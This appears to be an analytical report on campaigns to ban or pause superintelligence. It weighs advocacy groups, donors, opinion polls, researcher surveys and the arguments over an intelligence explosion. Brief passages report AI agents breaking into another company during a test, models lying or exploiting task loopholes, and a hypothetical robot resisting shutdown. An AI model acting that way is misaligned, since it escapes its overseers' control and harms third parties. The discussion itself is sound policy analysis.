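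Supporters of the campaign may not all want the same policy. ControlAI describes its British supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. A lawmaker could accept this and still prefer a treaty, a licensing system or more money for safety research over a ban. On the campaign page, the former defence secretary Lord Browne warns of catastrophic risks and says that "control must come first", but he doesn't say which law he wants.

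ControlAI also uses this method abroad. Early in 2026 it had one employee each in Canada and Germany, and the number of lawmakers they had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and the Future of Life Institute's Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. But Canadian legislators had other reasons to discuss AI in that period, and it's hard to know how much ControlAI contributed without the legislators' own account of why they held the hearings. The same applies to the two House of Lords debates for which ControlAI takes credit.

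Amadori, of ControlAI, has invited volunteers to form local groups and brief their own members of Congress. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, and he presents this as good for defence and economic competition. He also rejects slowing down on the way to superintelligence, because he thinks it would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

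The Sanders bill contains the ban that Miotti wanted, but it would also pause work on a much wider class of AI systems. ControlAI advised on the bill, so the difference suggests that its advice had limited influence on the sponsors. ControlAI may also lose some support over the wider pause, because a Republican who liked a narrow ban might well refuse to vote for a Bernie Sanders bill that halts most frontier development.

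*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI "a concrete chance" of achieving an international prohibition within a few years. That is slightly more than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. In the forum discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader complained that the only support for the 10% was a footnote saying the probabilities came mostly from "gut feeling". Another replied that people on the forum routinely use such numbers to express how confident they are.

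The second reader is right that a guess can be an honest way to state confidence, but the first has the better point for anyone deciding whether to donate. ControlAI can count the lawmakers it has briefed and those who agreed to support it, but not the votes it has changed, because there have been hardly any votes on superintelligence. A ban in one country would also still be far from a global ban. Even if five times as many briefings produced five times as many supporters, the estimate of success could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

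### Marches in London

PauseAI's organisers think that persuading lawmakers isn't enough. A politician may believe everything in a briefing and still do nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government wants to attract, and none of her voters have asked her to act. The organisers therefore want to build a group of voters that politicians can see and count, and protests are one way to make that group visible.

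In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. PauseAI considers this the largest AI safety protest until then. In November PauseAI UK organised another march through London to demand a pause and tighter regulation. Yeni Şafak gives the attendance only as "hundreds", so it is unclear which march was larger.

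Between the two marches, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and millions of people saw Jacob Coxon's warning. Despite this publicity, the November march was not far larger than the first and did not draw the thousands one might have expected. Practical reasons may have kept some people away, since a march takes up most of a day and many of the people who read Coxon's posts live far from London. Concern about AI may be widespread, but so far few people in Britain have been willing to march about it.

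The marchers who spoke to reporters in November shared the fear behind the petitions. Alastair, 60, talked about an "explosion in intelligence" that would lead to humanity losing control. Chris, 33, wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems and said this was separate from worries about cyber security. These few interviews don't show why everyone else came. PauseAI organised the February march with groups that mainly campaign about harms AI already causes, so some of the 300 marchers probably came for other reasons.

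### Wealthy donors and industry money

The accounts give some support to the natural criticism that a few rich people are paying for what looks like a popular movement. Buterin transformed the Future of Life Institute with one gift, and Good Ventures supplied about 70% of the recorded grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and 2024. Tallinn has donated to the Future of Life Institute and is on its board, and his money also reached MIRI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even MIRI's appeal to the public raised only $1.8 million from small donors, about a quarter of its annual spending.

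The Future of Life Institute replies that Buterin has no formal or informal part in its decisions, and that Tallinn has one of five votes and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It takes no money from governments, big technology companies or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse money from. It also says it has received more than 1,800 donations.

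The number of donations is the weakest part of this reply. If 1,800 people had each given $1,000, their gifts would total less than 0.3% of the value of Buterin's. A better answer is that his gift was unconditional. A donor who pays every year can threaten to stop, but Buterin has already handed over the money and can't easily use it to change the institute's policy, and there is no sign in its accounts that he has tried.

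A donor can have a large effect without giving any instructions. Buterin's money allows the institute to pay for polls, advertising and grants to allied groups, while a campaign with equally good arguments but no rich supporter may never get into a newspaper. An endowment also makes the institute less dependent on its donors and the public, because it could continue for years even if ordinary people lost interest. PauseAI has little money and relies on volunteers continuing to take part, so it is a better test of whether the cause can sustain itself. None of this has much bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is likely, since rich people can pay to publicise false warnings as well as true ones.

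Totals for "AI safety" funding can overstate how much money the campaigns have. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that advises Good Ventures, gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy gave another $60 million in 2025. These sums cover the whole field, including technical research and training programmes, and most of the recipients have never called for a ban. The OpenAI Foundation expected to spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, but this is little evidence that campaigns against OpenAI are well funded.

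AI companies and their investors spend money on politics too. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page by the linked safety groups AIGSI and AISGF, puts the industry's contributions to super PACs at "hundreds of millions of dollars". A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The groups want donations to oppose this spending, so they have a reason to choose a high figure, and they give no breakdown. Even $200 million would be more than four times the Future of Life Institute's total spending in 2025, and about ten times its spending excluding grants. The comparison is rough, since super PACs deal with every kind of AI rule and probably spend little on opposing a ban on superintelligence.

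## What surveys of the public and of AI researchers find

In American polls, more people have favoured pausing advanced AI than continuing to develop it, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, slightly fewer than half chose a pause. AI researchers are more evenly split. In the latest edition of the best-known survey of these researchers, as many wanted faster progress as wanted slower progress.

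### The poll released with the Statement on Superintelligence

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the full report of the poll that accompanied the call for a prohibition. The firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. The stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points accounts for random sampling error, but not for biased questions or for differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't.

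Sixty-four percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until someone has confirmed that it can be made safe and controllable. Only about a third of all adults chose a conditional ban like the one in the statement. Another 30% chose "never", though they would presumably accept a conditional ban as second best. Of the rest, 16% were content with development under current conditions, and 16% fell between that position and a ban.

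Max Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes the roughly 11% of adults who wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes rather than as quickly as possible, and who are hardly supporters of the prohibition he wants.

Respondents also rated several ways of governing AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Respondents rated each proposal separately and could support as many as they liked, so the 64% found a pause acceptable but didn't have to choose it over the alternatives. Regulating AI like software, which usually reaches customers without prior approval, ranked above the pause. Among people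 who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Before giving their views, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. They read that such systems could design even better AI, and that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The description also included the enormous benefits that supporters expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. Respondents then rated six benefits and six risks, ranging from the end of disease to human extinction. This material is reasonably balanced, and people need some information to give useful answers about a technology that is new to them. But the results show what Americans think after a short briefing from an organisation that wants a prohibition, whereas most voters won't have just weighed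 these benefits and risks when they think about AI policy.

Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, although they had just read in the briefing that many researchers do. About 64% thought that systems improving beyond human intervention were a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 65% thought the same about the concentration of power in whoever creates it. Support for a prohibition in this poll therefore doesn't depend on Good's argument. Campaigners can win over people who find a runaway process far-fetched, but they can't cite the 64% as evidence that the public fears one.

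Some answers suggest confusion. When the pollsters asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad reason. Some of these people may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably missed the "not" in the question.

Knowledgeable people also seemed more cautious. Of the 24% of respondents who did best on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who already worried about AI had an advantage. By contrast, of the respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group.

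### What changes when people have to choose

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development because of the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. Kommersant's *Politico* gives the same figures but describes a pause on *advanced* AI, which is considerably narrower.

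Excluding respondents who answered "don't know" raises support for a pause to 61%, close to the Future of Life Institute's 64%. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report a clear majority among people with an opinion, while an opponent could report that most Americans didn't choose a pause. The share of "don't know" answers was 16% among people who had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election and 13% among Democratic voters. It must have been above 22% among everyone else, many of whom probably hadn't voted.

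The two parties' voters also differed more than the campaigners' talk of unity suggests. Democratic voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, but Republican voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Milder measures have broader support. In another poll, which the Future of Life Institute cites in its newsletter, about 70% of Republicans considered oversight of AI companies very or extremely important. Republican support for the Sanders bill is probably lower than that.

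In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Interviews began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and one day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development. If alarming news raises support for a pause, the poll's 48% may be higher than usual. The two polls also differed in wording, year and sponsor, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap between 64% and 48% comes from offering respondents a choice.

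Older polls also suggest that wording can change the size of the majority for slowing or pausing AI without reversing it. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, launched with a YouGov poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow down the development and use of AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023). That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, in a poll designed to repeat and extend an earlier one by YouGov. It found slightly less support than the original and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* used two versions of a question about slowing AI, one with more detail, and still concluded that the American public clearly supported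 slowing down.

To measure the effect of wording properly, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, does this in its survey of AI researchers, as its *FAQ* explains. In the 2023 edition, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

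Questions about timing produced a much bigger difference in the latest edition, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. One would expect the dates to be close, since a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. If a change in wording can shift researchers' estimates by 56 years, the public's estimates are probably no more stable.

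All of these public polls are American. They give a British MP little idea of what her own voters would say about Sobel's bill.

### Agreeing with a pause and caring about one

People who tell pollsters they support a pause may rarely think about it. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, about 70% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Concern has probably grown since then. In the autumn of 2025, about half of American adults said they had thought about AI's long-term impact with some frequency.

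Even questions about fear can give contradictory impressions. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned AI could end the human race. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, 53% of the 1,770 adults in another YouGov survey that October said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. It would be strange for more people to expect extinction than to be concerned about it, though the news may have got worse in those seven months. Many who chose "somewhat likely" probably meant that extinction was possible, and hadn't formed an expectation they would act on.

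That 53% need not conflict with the 85% of chatbot users in the same survey who found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, although SmarterArticles thinks it does. The petitions mostly concern future systems, and a person can use today's chatbots while wanting to ban superintelligence. A more informative poll would ask people to rank AI against rents and hospital waiting times, or ask whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for a pause.

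Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Americans voted on about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Campaigners might see these votes as better evidence of public opinion on AI than any poll, because a town that blocks a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue.

The local ballots are good evidence of what voters think about data centres but weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence. The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and the strain on local infrastructure. Someone who wants superintelligence can still object to a noisy data centre nearby, and someone who fears extinction may welcome one for its tax payments because the company would otherwise build it in the next county. The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, because a town is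 much more likely to hold such a vote if a developer wants to build there. Like Lidstone's British petition, the ballots mainly show that AI can mobilise people when it affects their neighbourhood.

### What AI researchers want

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 but had collected the responses in December 2024, before the hacking incidents of July 2026 and a great deal of progress in AI.

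In one survey question, researchers chose which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. This split doesn't show whether AI researchers as a group want to slow down, and a "slower" pace isn't a pause. Those who chose "much slower" are closest to the petitioners, and their share had risen from 5% to only 9%.

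The same researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Since only 34% wanted slower progress, at least a third of those respondents must have preferred the current pace or a faster one, provided that the people who answered each question were similar. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

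Extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, so quoting only the 10% gives a misleading picture of the field's concerns.

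With a response rate of 10%, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer than others. AI Impacts addresses this concern fairly well for its 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. It paid respondents, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know they would be asked about extinction. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. The survey of more than 4,000 researchers had a response rate of only 4%, so its results are more vulnerable to this bias.

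This doesn't remove every bias. The people who run the survey did the check on researchers who had thought little about the subject, and it covered the risk of extinction, not the preferred pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which isn't the bias critics usually suspect. AI Impacts takes its names from conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so the survey probably also includes too few of their staff, who know the most about unreleased systems but also have the most to lose from a pause.

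Self-selection can bias results far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Its median estimate before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably arose because people who fear AI go to events about its dangers. Interviews can have the same weakness. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published conversations with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledged that the sample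 wasn't representative.

Different groups of AI specialists give very different answers about whether AI will turn out well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of its long-term impact. Specialists were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but a newspaper could report that most experts are optimistic or that most are not, depending on which survey it quoted.

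### Researchers on self-improving AI

The question closest to the petitions in the AI Impacts surveys is how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. In earlier editions, roughly half of the researchers gave it at least about an even chance. Those answers are now out of date, because the researchers gave them before AI systems did much AI research. Press accounts of the latest results leave this question out.

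In a more recent survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought recursive self-improvement was already possible, and another 21% expected it within two years. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it wasn't plausible at all.

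Nearly 40% of these researchers wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey and takes the majority for slowing or suspending development as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

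| Who answered | When | Slow down or pause | Carry on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | September–October 2025 | 64% for a pause until AI is proven safe | Rated separately | Future of Life Institute |
| American adults | September 2026 | 48% for a pause | 31% | The Blaze |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 34% for a slower pace | 29% for the current pace, 34% for a faster one | Portfolio |
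| AI researchers | October 2026 | Nearly 40% for slowing down, 15.7% for a suspension | About 25% for the current pace | Alliancy |

Researchers may have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, since the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation happened in between, but the last two rows aren't enough to show it. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, and the two groups of researchers weren't chosen in the same way. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points. There is also some reason to doubt that people answered carefully, because 5.9% told Cybernews that artificial superintelligence, which it defined as AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, already exists.

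For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen and what governments should do about it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

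The participants most often raised the concentration of power and the possibility that AI-assisted progress would accelerate in secret. Both can happen without a superintelligence, and neither necessarily calls for a ban. Twenty out of 25 is a high proportion, but Field and colleagues interviewed a small, prominent group, so the result doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers hold this view. The division between academics and company staff makes the shortage of company researchers in the AI Impacts survey more important, because the survey may understate the concern if the people closest to the technology take an explosion more seriously.

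### Why experts signed the pause letter

Surveys ask people about an idea in general rather than about a particular text they have signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, tried to find out what experts had meant by signing the 2023 pause letter. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all of the early signatories from MIT, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed.

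Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Some thought it was unrealistic, and several thought it wasn't the right step. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one anonymous respondent put it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter he had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole text.

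The signatories who replied all thought AI companies were moving too fast. They signed mainly for that reason and because they wanted somebody to notice. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak. Alan Winfield thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves, so he wanted to get regulators' attention. The signatories' worries included misinformation, job losses, unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

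The experts could still sign honestly, because people often support a public statement when they agree with its general direction. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand told the students that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this. But the letter owed much of its authority to its expert signatories, and it asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". A reader who took every expert's signature as a warning about that risk read more into it than many of the experts intended.

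Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, and those who did may have been the most anxious to explain that they disagreed with parts of the letter. They also chose early signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, so the tens of thousands of people who signed later may have had other reasons. The results are also hard to apply to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It makes one demand instead of a long list of proposals, and a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would have less reason to sign it.

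## The arguments among researchers for and against a legal limit

Most petitions state a demand and leave the argument for it to their supporters. The argument is easier to follow in longer texts such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and it has four steps:

1. AI systems that improve AI may soon produce a superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control one.
3. Competition keeps companies and countries from holding back voluntarily.
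4. Governments should therefore limit the development by law.

The argument doesn't require certainty about any of the first three steps. Someone who sees a 30% chance of superintelligence within a few years, and a 50% chance that it would then escape control, puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that one of these probabilities is close to zero, or that the law would fail or do more harm than it prevents.

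### Whether self-improvement will run away

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) makes the most prominent case that such an explosion could happen. Chan and Winter's more than 20 co-authors include Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks. They argue that only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, but a company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, which could add the equivalent of millions more. Those millions would build better successors, and years of progress might take only months. Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

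According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press report, the researchers calling for state control accept that hardware shortages, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues, who put the loop below the point of self-sustaining acceleration, reach that result by a calculation that is worth following, because most of the dispute is about one number in it. Let *r* be the proportional rise in research productivity that AI researchers get from a model one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In recent years research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually, so the economists assume that 15% more research effort eventually yields about 15% more efficiency. Past models also suggest that the index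 rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency on a logarithmic scale. One extra point therefore leads to

$$g = 6.5 \times r$$

further points. If *g* is above 1, each point more than pays for the next and progress accelerates by itself. This happens when *r* is above about 0.15, the 15% threshold.

To estimate *g*, the economists took Anthropic staff's claim of a fourfold productivity gain and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% a point, so *g* is about 0.6. A one-point improvement would lead to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. Such a loop would amplify progress considerably but would not produce runaway growth.

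The economists think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. Replacing it with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR brings *g* down to between 0.14 and 0.28. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *g* in a similar range, 0.1 to 0.2.

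Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research. The company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview appears to reach the same 80% rate on three-hour coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap is large, and a fully automated research programme would have to complete a series of many tasks that take people weeks.

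Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. Later evidence contradicts this. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam couldn't have seen this, since much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released.

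The pace of progress can double even if the feedback loop dies out. In the economists' model, a steady loop of strength *g* multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *g*). The part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI therefore corresponds to a *g* of roughly 0.4. The true value could be higher because the effect takes time to build up.

| Evidence used | Further points from each point (*g*) |
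|---|---|
| Naam's estimate | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Technical workers' reports to METR | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| METR's findings at Anthropic, as Infobae gives them | About 0.4, or 0.2 to 0.6 over METR's range |
| Anthropic staff's fourfold gain, as Cunningham and colleagues use it | About 0.6 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | More than 1 |

All these values describe the past, and the loop has been getting stronger. Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points. If the staff are right and the new model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the loop has already passed the threshold. But the staff's estimate is doubtful.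 METR treated these informal poll answers as very weak evidence, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR's report has its own weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could show competitors how to go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

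### What could stop the loop

An intelligence explosion could be slowed if a million AI researchers accomplish much less than a million times what one does, as they may. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, and that the gains sometimes stop altogether. If this holds, going from thousands of researchers to millions would lose most of its expected effect. However, his evidence comes from today's agents, and he admits he would like more of it.

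Computing power could also limit an intelligence explosion, because AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas, and running more of these systems doesn't create more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that complicates this reply, because it finds that algorithms have improved mainly at large scale, where developers also need a lot of computing power.

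The self-improvement loop could also be limited to a narrow area. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is such a field and expects the same sudden leap there that AI made in mathematics. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the usual inference that superintelligence in every domain would soon follow. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A system that gets better at raising test scores might not get better at diplomacy or running a factory. A related problem, raised in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, is that outside easily checked fields AI may first have to learn from far fewer examples.

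Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, reviewed such obstacles in a note published by METR (2026). They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a runaway is under way, but these reasons don't bring its probability close to zero.

The case for a legal limit also doesn't depend entirely on a runaway intelligence explosion. Noah Smith, an economics writer who is agnostic about the explosion, argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that ordinary rapid progress will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Scepticism about the loop therefore changes what a law should target and how urgent it is. If Naam is right, governments have time to measure progress and could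 write a limit that takes effect when the loop strengthens, but if Chan and colleagues are right, a government that waits for proof may have only months to act on it.

Limiting AI's role in improving AI is a narrower alternative to banning superintelligence. In 2024 a group of scientists that included Turing Award winners proposed a red line under which AI should not improve itself or other AI unless people both explicitly approve the work and help with it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up this proposal and notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Requiring people to help rules out full automation, which managers could simply authorise under a similar red line that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split over whether regulators should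 set red lines at all.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Scher and colleagues base their pessimism on how developers make AI systems. Engineers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Afterwards, nobody can directly give the model a particular goal. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Harder problems may appear only in systems too capable for people to correct.

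Stuart Russell made a more general argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't fear death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off. Almost any fixed goal gives a capable machine some reason to stay on and gather resources. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

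Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks this fear comes from confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would not have it unless people built it in. In an online debate that year, Russell answered that the coffee robot would be dangerous even without it. LeCun replied that engineers would give a robot other objectives to restrain it and would fix whatever went wrong. He later compared present worries about AI to demanding in 1925 that somebody work out how to control jet airliners.

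The comparison with aircraft supports LeCun's case less than he suggests. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, but the petitioners fear a failure that nobody can correct afterwards. Russell's account also fits the events of July 2026 better than LeCun's. OpenAI's agents had no evolutionary past and apparently no ambition to rule anyone, yet they broke into another company while working on a test.

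LeCun could still be right that better designs will solve the problem. Bengio and Hinton, who are much more worried, have also suggested designs. Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Hinton often points out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The exception he gives is a baby controlling its mother, and in 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct.

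No one has shown that any of these proposals would work on a superintelligence, and the leading companies don't build their main products on any of them, so the second step of the argument is currently correct. That may change, which is a good reason to prefer a conditional prohibition to a permanent one.

LeCun also doubts that scaling up language models will lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban that covered only superintelligence would have little effect on the companies that make these models, since they couldn't have built it anyway. His doubts are a stronger argument against compute limits, which would restrict useful models to prevent a superintelligence they couldn't become.

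### Whether competition rules out restraint

Each developer may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (yohasebe, 2026), Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory stopped, the main effect would be to put a different one in the lead. Scher and colleagues describe the same problem and conclude that only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments would solve it.

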